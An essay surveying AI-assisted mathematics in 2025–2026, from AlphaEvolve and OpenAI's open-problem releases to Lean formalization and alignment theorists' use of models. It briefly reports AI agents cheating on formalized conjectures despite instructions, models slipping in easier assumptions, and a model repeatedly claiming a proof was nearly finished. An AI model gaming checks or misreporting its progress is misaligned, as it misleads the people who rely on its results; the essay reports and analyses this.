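Some systems search for an answer that a program can score. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write short Python programs that construct mathematical objects, then makes new programs from those that score best. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tested it in 2025 with Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and two DeepMind mathematicians. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of their 67 problems and equalled the best known answer to another 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have matched any one of these results in a few months, whereas his group needed a day or two for each, often in fields they did not know well.

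Most questions have no score to improve, and for these a language model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, asked ChatGPT about a method that Yurii Nesterov had published in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a function. The method speeds up if its earlier steps were large, and nobody had proved that it always settles at the minimum instead of overshooting forever. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but some of the steps before each error were correct and useful, and Ryu put those into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

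Ryu checked everything himself. The alternative is to formalize the proof so that a computer can check it, which used to take far too much work for everyday use. Thomas Hales needed about 20 work-years to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic said its Claude model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Claude was translating a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's existing proof, not finding a new one.

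Lean then checks the formal proof. A strict checker is especially useful for AI-written proofs, because AI agents sometimes cheat. The Next Web reported that when DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 formalized conjectures, 14% cheated despite instructions not to.

### First Proof: questions with unpublished answers

When a model solves a public problem, most of the answer may already have been in its training text. First Proof, a project by mathematicians, avoids this by using research questions whose answers the contributors know but have never posted online. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that they wanted problems that required some originality, more than a mixture of standard techniques.

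In February 2026 the organizers released ten questions and gave entrants a week. AI models solved over half of them, with varying amounts of human help. The rules barred people from contributing mathematics, but this was hard to enforce. For some problems, OpenAI had people choose the best of a few attempts to submit, and it conceded that its process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. Choosing the best attempt requires judging which proof is right, a task that Leike's plan left to people, so the February score reflects the judgement of experts as well as the ability of the models.

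In the stricter second batch, the organizers tested four AI systems on ten new problems under controlled conditions, using models publicly available in late May 2026. Expert referees marked the answers for correctness and exposition. Tao (2026) reported in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, that seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Computing costs ranged from tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The seven successes combine results from all four systems, so it is possible that no single system solved all seven.

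This is probably the fairest measurement of what released models could do by mid-2026, but it covers only the third part of a theoretical result, the proof. The contributors chose questions they had already answered, so somebody had already found each question worth asking and knew that an argument of reasonable length would settle it.

### Open problems before the summer of 2026

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which are now collected in a public database. Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that AI had helped solve about 50 of them and that about 600 remained open. Almost all of the 50 had practically no literature beyond one or two mentions by Erdős, and each solution combined an obscure technique with some other known result.

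According to Tao, systematic studies found that an AI tool solved any given problem only 1% or 2% of the time, and people mostly heard about the successes. He knew of three attempts to run the best models on every problem in the collection, but these had not lately produced any new solutions by AI alone. He compared the models to machines that can jump two metres in the dark. They can reach the top of any low wall, but they can't climb partway up a high one, hold on there and help others up.

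On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows like *n* to a power slightly above 1, which falls towards 1 as *n* increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the power above 1 by a fixed amount. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed positive δ, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny in practice, since *n*^0.014 reaches 2 only when there are about 3 × 10²¹ points, but any fixed gain refutes the conjecture.

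Outside mathematicians checked this result after OpenAI sent them the proof privately, and nine of them, including Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Jacob Tsimerman, wrote a 19-page companion paper. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) quotes Gowers calling the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

### The "Ten advances"

At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It said there had been no progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade. An early version of its Astra model found the arguments. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean.

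The results were cheap, but readers disagreed about the cost per problem. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quoted OpenAI's estimate that finding all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in computation at an existing model's prices, or about $200 per problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took the figure to be a limit of $2,000 per problem. More seriously, he noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. If the model had failed on 990 more problems, and each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per solution would be about a hundred times higher than a count of the successes suggests.

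There is some evidence that Astra was not the only model with this ability. According to Marcus in *Two critical updates re*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reported that the company had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours using Fable, a model it had already released. The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic's researchers knew that each problem had a solution and which way the answer went.

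### The release of 6 October 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the affair, comparing it to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess.

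Four weeks later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same internal model. The company grouped them into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes further consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. For most problems the company gave the model a single prompt. The prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open", according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

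The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but could rule out only thin regions near 0 and 1 that narrow as the imaginary part grows in size. The new paper rules out real parts above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal". According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, this paper did not come from the standard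 three-hour procedure, and people edited it for readability.

This time OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the company claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. If so, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. That is several times the 1% or 2% Tao gave in March. He had expected the same rate for famous problems, and many of these were famous. But Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) that OpenAI had not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the failures have anything in common.

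### What mathematicians have checked since

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error in one had invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for mathematics at this level.

Counts of the formal proofs differ. The Indian Express reported formal proofs for 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts (42%), while Hindustan Times reported code for only 127 of the solved problems. Some of the difference may arise because one newspaper counted manuscripts and the other counted problems. Leech and colleagues said nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

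That is more worrying for some results than for others. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function already in Lean's standard library, so there is little room for a mistake in translation. But the 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new results from the release, both unconfirmed. The proof is meant to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in fractions.

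A preprint argued that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result did not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. If so, the theorem would still hold, provided that its formal statement is right. But readers who wanted to learn from the paper could not rely on the Lean proof as a check on the paper's reasoning.

thezvi thought the verification must be pretty good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had. That is reasonable for the results with Lean proofs. For the rest, a few days is a short time. Henry Wilton, whose reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), expected it to take months to check and digest the proofs he cared about, and found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality. Even so, it would take an improbable number of errors to make the release unimportant. If nine in ten of the claimed full solutions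 failed, more than 20 would remain.

### How new the ideas are

Henry Yuen had already worked on one of the ten August problems, which concerns games for two players who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. The problem is to prove that if the players can't always win a single game, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. In 2016 Yuen proved only a slower, polynomial fall. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he wrote that the AI proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already know. A month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and made little progress.

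In October, Roman Sauer also found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object from ergodic theory. He called the solutions deeply creative. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in the August proofs.

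A reader's comment on the blog vzocca quotes Tsimerman as saying that he had briefly tried to build a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. He reportedly said he had thought of the decisive step in the eventual refutation, but that it seemed "very scary" because it often doesn't work out. A model that can try an unpromising idea for a few dollars has an advantage over a person who must spend months on it.

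These accounts are compatible. The proofs mostly combine existing techniques, sometimes from distant fields, in ways that the leading experts had not found or had not dared to pursue. Human mathematicians usually work this way too. Tao said in March that in a typical top-journal paper, known methods solve about 80% of the problem and the author invents something for the rest. He had not yet seen an AI do that last part. The zeta paper may be an example of such invention, since it proves a new sieve (a tool for estimating how many numbers survive a set of conditions), though it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues found one later preprint that builds on the paper, and four other papers in the release cite it. Others are therefore already using the result, but it is too early to say whether they will use the sieve elsewhere, which would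 be better evidence of a new idea.

### Who asked, and in whose terms

The table sorts the main results by who posed the question, who found the proof, and who has judged the result. All the original questions used standard definitions.

| Result | Question | Proof | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's method, 2025 | Nesterov's work of 1983 | Ryu and ChatGPT together | Ryu checked it and thought a top optimization journal would take it |
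| First Proof, 2026 | Mathematicians who knew the answers | AI systems, with some human help in the first batch | Expert referees, in the second batch |
| Points at unit distance, May 2026 | Erdős, 1946 | OpenAI's model; Sawin found the value of δ | Nine mathematicians, in a companion paper |
| "Ten advances", August 2026 | Earlier researchers | OpenAI's model | Lean, with specialists beginning to read the proofs |
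| October release, 2026 | Mostly earlier researchers; OpenAI chose the list | OpenAI's model | Lean for some; mathematicians have only begun |

Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. Wilton described open problems as a resource that the community built up over decades or centuries. OpenAI used these problems without asking, and the Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not requested the work. Before the release, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions.

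The best counterexample is a discovery about shuffled cards. The possible orders of a deck form a network in which each link swaps two cards. The interval between two orders contains every order on an upward path from one to the other. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues wanted intervals with the largest possible value of a certain measure of complexity, and in October 2025 they had AlphaEvolve search for some overnight. It produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg realized that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2, and the group then found that these intervals formed enormous cubes in many dimensions. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine. Williamson said mathematicians had overlooked the structure for 50 years.

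AlphaEvolve found the construction while searching for something else, and the mathematicians recognised what it had found. They deserve the credit for the new question of why cubes appear there at all.

Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two colleagues worked more closely with an AI system. They were studying ways to place a sphere inside certain geometric spaces, and had noticed a pattern appearing much earlier than theory predicted. A system built on Google's Gemini model proved a simple case. The proof revealed a structure they had not seen, which they used to work out how a much more general argument should go. The system then filled in the details. Vakil asked whether the idea came from the model or from them. If it came from the model, this meets part of the test for AI-originated progress, because specialists used an argument that an AI produced first. But those specialists had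 asked for the proof and chosen the simple case themselves.

Quanta Magazine also reported that in some cases an AI system formulates a conjecture and proves it with little human involvement. So AI systems can produce questions, but it is harder to produce questions that other mathematicians find worth working on, and none of these cases clearly shows an AI system doing that. None involved a new definition that mathematicians adopted either, so they don't test the ARC researcher's claim that people recognise good definitions much more easily than they invent them. Although the October release impressed thezvi as much as anyone, he agreed that nobody could yet show that AI was better than people at making conjectures, but he expected someone to show it soon.

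### Tao's account, and what would count as a test

Tao's own work shows the same division on a small scale. He told Patel that his papers now contain more code, more plots and deeper literature searches, and that writing them without AI would take about five times as long, though he would not have written them that way before. A paper like those he wrote in 2020 would still take him nearly as long, because he solves the hardest part with pen and paper. He said AI had made his papers "richer and broader, but not necessarily deeper". He was describing the models of March 2026, and opinions have changed quickly since. In December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, thought AI useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

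Tao also suggested why conjectures might lag behind proofs. Developers can train a model on whether Lean accepts its proofs, but judging a conjecture or a strategy takes experts and time. His example is Carl Friedrich Gauss, who tabulated prime numbers and guessed that there are about *x*/ln *x* of them below *x*. For a million, the formula gives about 72,400, and the true number is 78,498. A program could have scored how well the formula fit, but not how important the guess was in starting a new field, analytic number theory, and leading mathematicians to think of the primes as if they were random.

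He made a related point in an August lecture, saying that AI does well in mathematics largely because people spent centuries building the definitions and theories it uses (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). At Caltech on 9 October, he called open problems "lighthouses", useful because people explore the surrounding territory on the way to them. He worried that reaching them too quickly would stop people from finding other ideas.

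Tsimerman is more confident in AI. In July 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, he predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay by another mathematician, called the prediction irresponsible, particularly because it demoralizes young researchers. That may be a good reason to be careful about making the prediction, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction is true. After the October release, the prediction looks cautious about proofs, but there is still little evidence either way about definitions.

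Peter Sarnak has proposed testing a theorem-proving system on a conjecture that Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916. The conjecture sets a limit on the size of each prime-numbered term in a particular sequence. Anyone who can multiply out a long product can compute the terms. The second is −24, and the conjecture requires it to lie between about −90.5 and 90.5. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s, using a large body of theory that other mathematicians had built for different purposes. Sarnak would give the system only the elementary statement and withhold the theory. To succeed, the system would have to develop the concepts it needed or find a simpler proof that everybody has missed.

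## What alignment theorists report from using AI

Alignment theorists need proofs too, but they usually have to find the right definitions first. Several have described publicly how much AI helps with each task. In March 2026, a LessWrong user asked in *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* whether anyone was already making a serious attempt to use AI for this research. The user hoped that models could explain their advances well enough for skilled people to pick up the main ideas.

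The main account appears to be from John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations with David Lorell. He wrote that Lorell tried to hand something to a language model about once a day. He said the models helped most as "Google Search Plus Plus", bringing up known facts relevant to the problem. They often wrote useful code and occasionally combined a few known facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

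Later, a reader asked whether two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were any different. The reader had noticed no significant difference but admitted to having become lazy about testing. One of the two theorists replied that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had sped up their coding dramatically even before Fable, and that the models otherwise still served mostly as a search engine. Lorell, apparently the writer of another reply, considered the question undecided. He was testing both models hard and had so far found them better at things earlier models already did fairly well.

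### A proof that people had failed to find

Lorell had a more definite result the same summer. He and Wentworth study natural latents, hidden variables that account for what two sets of observations have in common. They hope these variables can explain why different minds, such as a person and an AI, arrive at the same concepts.

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 100 times, giving results *X*, then flips the same coin another 100 times, giving results *Y*. The identity of the coin is a natural latent. Once you know it, knowing *X* doesn't help you predict *Y*. You can also identify the coin with near certainty from either batch alone.

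These conditions usually hold only approximately, and theorists measure the error in bits of information. For a latent *V*, the total error is

*I*(*X*;*Y*|*V*) + *I*(*V*;*Y*|*X*) + *I*(*V*;*X*|*Y*)

The first term is how much *X* and *Y* still tell you about each other once you know *V*. The other two are how much each batch adds to what the other has already told you about *V*. Wentworth and Lorell call this the stochastic version, because *V* may involve some randomness of its own. A deterministic natural latent, Γ, has to be a function of the data, such as "the first batch was mostly heads". It also has to meet a stricter standard, since people should be able to work it out almost exactly from *X* alone or from *Y* alone. Its total error is

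*I*(*X*;*Y*|Γ) + *H*(Γ|*X*) + *H*(Γ|*Y*)

where *H*(Γ|*X*) is how uncertain you remain about Γ after seeing *X*.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one exists too. In 2025 they offered a bounty for a proof, then spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair. Gillen and Harwood then studied the simplest case, in which every variable takes only two values. They suggested that the problem would make a good test case for automated theorem provers, and that one might solve it within a year or two.

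They were about right. In the summer of 2026 Lorell spent roughly a month trying different ways of getting language models to write the proof in Lean. The proof shows that, for any *X* and *Y* with finitely many values, some Γ has a total error of at most *C* times that of any *V*, where *C* is 1771. This guarantee is very weak: if *V* has an error of 0.001 bits, Γ can have an error of 1.771 bits, which is useless in the two-coin example because the coin's identity is only one bit. Numerical tests suggest that the true value of *C* is about 2, which would allow an error of only 0.002 bits. Readers soon lowered the proven value, to 698 with Fable and later to 96.

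As in most of the mathematical results, people posed the question and chose the definitions, and models found the proof, here under Lorell's direction.

### What the proof left for people to check

Lean could confirm that every step was valid, but readers still had to decide whether the theorem was the one Lorell had meant to prove. One commenter had seen models add assumptions that made the task easier. This commenter had already written a formal version of the conjecture without AI, and connected Lorell's proof to it with a little extra code. That is good evidence that the theorem is the intended one, because it doesn't rely on any model's judgement.

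Another commenter had asked a team of Sol and Opus agents to look for tricks in the proof, and they found none. Somebody replied that reading AI-written text might put the reviewing models in the same frame of mind as the model that wrote it, including a readiness to cheat. Jacob Pfau, who works at Resolution, an organisation that aims to automate alignment research, has a more general version of this worry. Lorell says Resolution uses roughly the same method he did. Pfau argues that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model or a few closely related models do most of a field's research, they may all make the same mistake, with nobody independent to notice it. He adds that small judgement calls occur at every stage of the work, so people can't simply separate them out and check them.

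Mistakes about definitions are easy to make. In the same discussion, one reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations. The reader checked the formal definitions and was satisfied with them, but then noticed that the original proof covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended. A revised version soon covered both.

The proof has also taught people very little so far. Lorell did not write it out in English and had not gone through its details carefully. A commenter asked why there seemed to be no common-sense proof. Perhaps the field lacks a theory that would make the argument short, or perhaps the conjecture is unnatural. Lorell did not know, but hoped that a simpler proof would help. He expected a bound close to the true value to reveal much more about the problem, because a proof of a loose bound can succeed for reasons that have little to do with why the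 statement is true.

The specialists gained confidence in something they already believed. One of them, the reader who extended the theorem, used a great many tokens on it but didn't think it was particularly important to the wider research programme.

### A sceptic's change of mind

Wentworth's account is useful because he had been reluctant to give AI credit. Two years earlier he had reported that models were little help, even with code. Several people suspected that he and Lorell were using them badly, but one of them sat in on a coding session and concluded that the pair's problems really were harder than his own. In 2025 Wentworth compared language models to smartphones and wrote that he felt heavy users were mostly moving backwards while he stayed where he was.

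By the summer of 2026 he thought models had been speeding up important parts of the pair's work for about four months. He was about 80% confident that people using models and Lean had settled both of the bounty problems on natural latents, though he had not looked at Lorell's proof. Claude Code could write all the code for his day-to-day experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, and he usually felt able to tell from the graphs whether the code was wrong. But he still found Claude's interpretations of the results and its suggestions about what to do next mostly useless.

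The other bounty problem concerned redunds, Wentworth and Lorell's term for variables about which either of two observations alone tells you as much as both together. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* offered $500 to anyone who could show that a particular kind of redund always exists, at least approximately. This redund would contain nearly all the information in every other redund and be nearly a function of the data. Grisha Pochuev, an independent researcher, found a counterexample with the help of language models and Lean. Wentworth found the counterexample fairly readable and was mostly convinced. He valued it at $300, based on how thoroughly it ruled out similar conjectures.

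Pochuev's success is some evidence against Wentworth's 2023 view that AI would mainly help people who already understood the problem. Pochuev described it as a small example of how models and Lean can help independent researchers contribute to mathematics. But Wentworth and Lorell had already turned their vague question into a precise one, which was arguably the part that required an expert.

Wentworth's reports are weaker evidence about conceptual work because he avoids using AI for it, so he might be among the last to notice if a model became good at it. He generally avoids any use in which the model seems to be thinking with him or for him, because he considers such uses addictive and bad for his own thinking. He makes an exception for proofs. A model searching for a proof seems to him to make a huge number of guesses with little of the kind of thinking he does, and Lean makes this practical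 by rejecting the bad guesses. Lorell's daily attempts to pass work to models are a better test, and as of March they had failed for nearly everything new.

### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. The centre wants to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, in enough detail to predict its behaviour without running it. Mathematicians can already make such predictions for some simple computations. For example, they can estimate, without testing any numbers, that about one in 14 numbers near a million is prime. Nobody can similarly estimate how often GPT-5.6 will solve a given type of maths problem, so the only way to find out is to give it the problems and count how many it solves.

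ARC hopes to use such explanations to predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, and then to train models to behave better. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computation has a good explanation. But the plan also needs an automatic search that finds explanations about as easily as training finds the behaviour, and he thinks that is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' labour obsolete.

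Christiano wrote that ARC's researchers already use extensive AI assistance and that models can automate more and more of the technical work. ARC was hiring an automation lead to build better tools, organise its use of AI and secure access to models and computing power. He did not specify what the AI assistance was or name a result that depended on it. It could be mainly code and routine proofs, which would fit what Wentworth and Lorell reported.

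He was more doubtful about conceptual work. He thought AI systems' strategic decisions and conceptual research might remain "slop", output optimised to look good in the short term, and gave this as one reason to start on an ambitious theory now instead of leaving it to later researchers with better AI. He also feared that people would struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust and use them. These are forecasts about a future crisis, not reports of what ARC has seen from current models. But Christiano has acted on them by choosing to spend at least six months mainly on ARC's research rather than on gaining time for AI to do it.

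### Posts that say who did what

Some researchers now state which parts of a result came from AI. Mikhail Mironov does this unusually clearly in *Failure of the coding theorem for randomized stopping machines* (2026). His subject comes from Aram Ebtekar and Michael K. Cohen's proposal for a safer agent, which hands control to a mentor in certain situations. They aim to guarantee that the agent never causes any sufficiently simple event before the mentor does. For instance, if dropping an anvil on its own head counts as simple, the agent will not do it unless the mentor has done it first.

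The guarantee requires a way to measure how simple an event is. For ordinary strings of symbols, theorists have two measures that agree. One is the length *K*(*x*) of the shortest program that outputs the string *x*, and the other is the probability **m**(*x*) that a randomly chosen program outputs it. The classical coding theorem states that

*K*(*x*) = −log₂ **m**(*x*) + *O*(1)

where *O*(1) is an error that stays below a fixed limit however long the string is. A string with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ therefore has a program about 20 bits long, give or take that constant. Mironov's post shows that the corresponding theorem fails for machines that decide partly at random when to stop.

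Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of idealised agents, posed the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the main theorem. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs in the appendix, except for one that Wyeth had sketched. Fable and Astra drafted the text, which Mironov edited and rewrote. So by mid-2026 a model could supply the central proof in new alignment theory after a person had posed the problem. This was a much larger contribution than Wentworth had described in March.

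In 2025 Wyeth suspected that much recent progress in language models was an illusion, and he noted that their few mathematical discoveries mostly came from trying many combinations. By late that year he was much more impressed with the models but still knew of no very convincing original insight from one.

The AI had a smaller part in *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), by a researcher whom Richard Ngo mentored. The paper treats a person at different times as a series of players who may not trust each other. Suppose a project takes two days of work. Finishing it is worth 3, resting on both days is worth 1, and working for only one day is worth 0. Someone who plans to rest on both days, whatever happens, can't gain by changing only one day, because a single day's work is wasted, but they would gain by changing both. The author calls such a plan a time-slice Nash equilibrium and uses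 the idea to study self-sabotage and threats that a person might not carry out.

The author used Claude Opus 5.5 extensively to find and understand earlier work and to draft some of the mathematics, then reviewed and substantially rewrote all of it. The author says the final definition, which describes versions of a person coordinating across different possible histories, is their own. An earlier post, *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, had already proposed a version of Nash equilibrium for different moments of the same agent, so that idea probably predates the model's help.

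Such disclosures are voluntary, and LessWrong users disagree about how much they should cover. Wyeth wanted a label on every post whose author used a language model at any stage, and a way to filter those posts out. He did not trust the models and feared that more powerful ones might manipulate readers. Others replied that most posts would need the label, because writers routinely ask models to check for errors. One of them had published a post with a serious misreading of a paper, which a model would have caught at once. Wyeth's label would not distinguish Mironov's post from one whose author had only asked a model to check for misreadings, so readers need a list like Mironov's to assign credit for a theorem.

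Readers can also misjudge AI-written text. One user recalled someone offering an AI-written comment as a decent example. After others objected, that person agreed that it meant less than it had seemed to. Leike's plan depends on people noticing this kind of problem, which this reader did only with help.

### Two near misses

An AI-originated advance, by the test proposed earlier, would be a question, definition or argument that an AI produced first and specialists then adopted. Two of these cases come close to meeting that test, leaving aside Abram Demski's project on when to trust an AI.

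Pochuev's counterexample changed what specialists believed, since Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a proof. If a model found the construction, it arguably originated an argument that specialists accepted. But Wentworth wrote only that Pochuev had used models and Lean heavily, so the decisive idea may have been Pochuev's, with the models filling in and checking details.

The AI's part is easier to see in the other case, which comes from the discussion of Lorell's proof. Lorell's theorem adds up all the errors. One reader hoped for a stronger result, with a Γ that was at least as good as *V* on the first error (the dependence left between *X* and *Y*) and whose other errors were at most some constant times those of *V*. Another reader posted a reply from Claude Opus 5 showing that this is impossible.

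Claude's example is short enough to check by hand. *X* is a fair coin flip, and *Y* is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. *V* reveals *X* 10% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. *V* leaves 0.478 bits of dependence between *X* and *Y*, and its other errors come to 0.047 bits. A constant Γ, which reveals nothing, leaves 0.531 bits of dependence, which is too much. Every other Γ has other errors of at least 0.469 bits, ten times as large as those of *V*. If *V* reveals *X* only 1% of the time, the ratio rises to a hundred, so no fixed constant factor can work. Lorell's theorem still holds because it adds the errors together. Setting Γ equal to *X* gives a total of 0.469 bits, less than *V*'s 0.525.

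Claude also explained that the failure occurs because a random latent can mix two options in any proportion, while a function of the data has to pick one. It then proposed a replacement conjecture in which theorists could give the first error more or less weight. Here an AI posed a question and had a sensible reason for asking it. The reader who had wanted the stronger theorem agreed that it was false, but was already looking at a different way to weaken it. Nobody in the discussion took up Claude's question, so it fails the test for now.

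All these cases come from LessWrong, so they leave out alignment theory that appears only in academic papers, which may contain a clear counterexample. They also come from a small circle of people who were willing to experiment with AI and write about it.

Successful attempts are more likely to be reported. After Lorell announced his proof, one commenter described prompting Fable for about two weeks on the same problem. Fable claimed a similar result, but it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times. The commenter asked for a formal version, was told by Fable for a week that only a couple more sessions were needed, and gave up. Another commenter had used spare quota to run models on the conjecture, also without success. Both were replying to Lorell's post, and without it they might not have reported their attempts publicly.

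## One project in detail: AI-assisted results on when to trust an AI

In 2026 Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, released the working record of an unfinished project on when people can justifiably trust an AI. The record includes recordings of his meetings, his chats with an AI model and the model's summaries. In the project, which he describes in *What comes with cheap math?*, he models the person and the AI as idealised reasoners and looks for conditions under which the person should rely on the AI.

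Demski hopes the same mathematics can describe both how people make scientific and philosophical progress and how AI systems improve over time. It might then help explain when a self-improving AI would stay trustworthy. He also has in mind people who have to give an AI feedback on moral questions they are unsure how to answer.

### Probabilities for statements nobody has proved

His idealised reasoners are called logical inductors, and they come from MIRI. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a gap in probability theory, which handles uncertainty about the world but not uncertainty about the result of a calculation you haven't finished. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Until you compute the digit, 10% seems a sensible probability. But if the claim is true, it follows logically from any basic fact, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and under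 the laws of probability a claim can't be less likely than something that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A slow process proves theorems one by one, and traders buy and sell shares ahead of it. Suppose the price of shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents, digit after digit. A trader who sold one share for each digit would make an average profit of about 20 cents a share as the digits became known.

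A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit in this way, meaning that no strategy computable in polynomial time (roughly, without the computation growing too fast as the days go by) can earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. So if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price for late digits has to approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues gave a computable procedure that meets this standard. It simulates the traders and sets prices they can't exploit.

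One consequence is that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. Very roughly,

*E*<sub>now</sub>(φ | *P*<sub>later</sub>(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

This means that, supposing it will later give φ a probability above *p*, the reasoner now gives φ a probability of at least about *p*. Demski's question replaces the later self with another reasoner, such as an AI.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of unproved statements. But Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called it theoretically interesting and ultimately impractical. The procedure wastes computing power and doesn't choose what to reason about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes. Even a correct proof that one logical inductor will eventually be right to trust another could be no help in deciding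 whether it should do so next year.

### When to let an expert decide

Demski took his condition for trust from philosophy. According to *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), you defer to an expert when you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own for every decision you might face.

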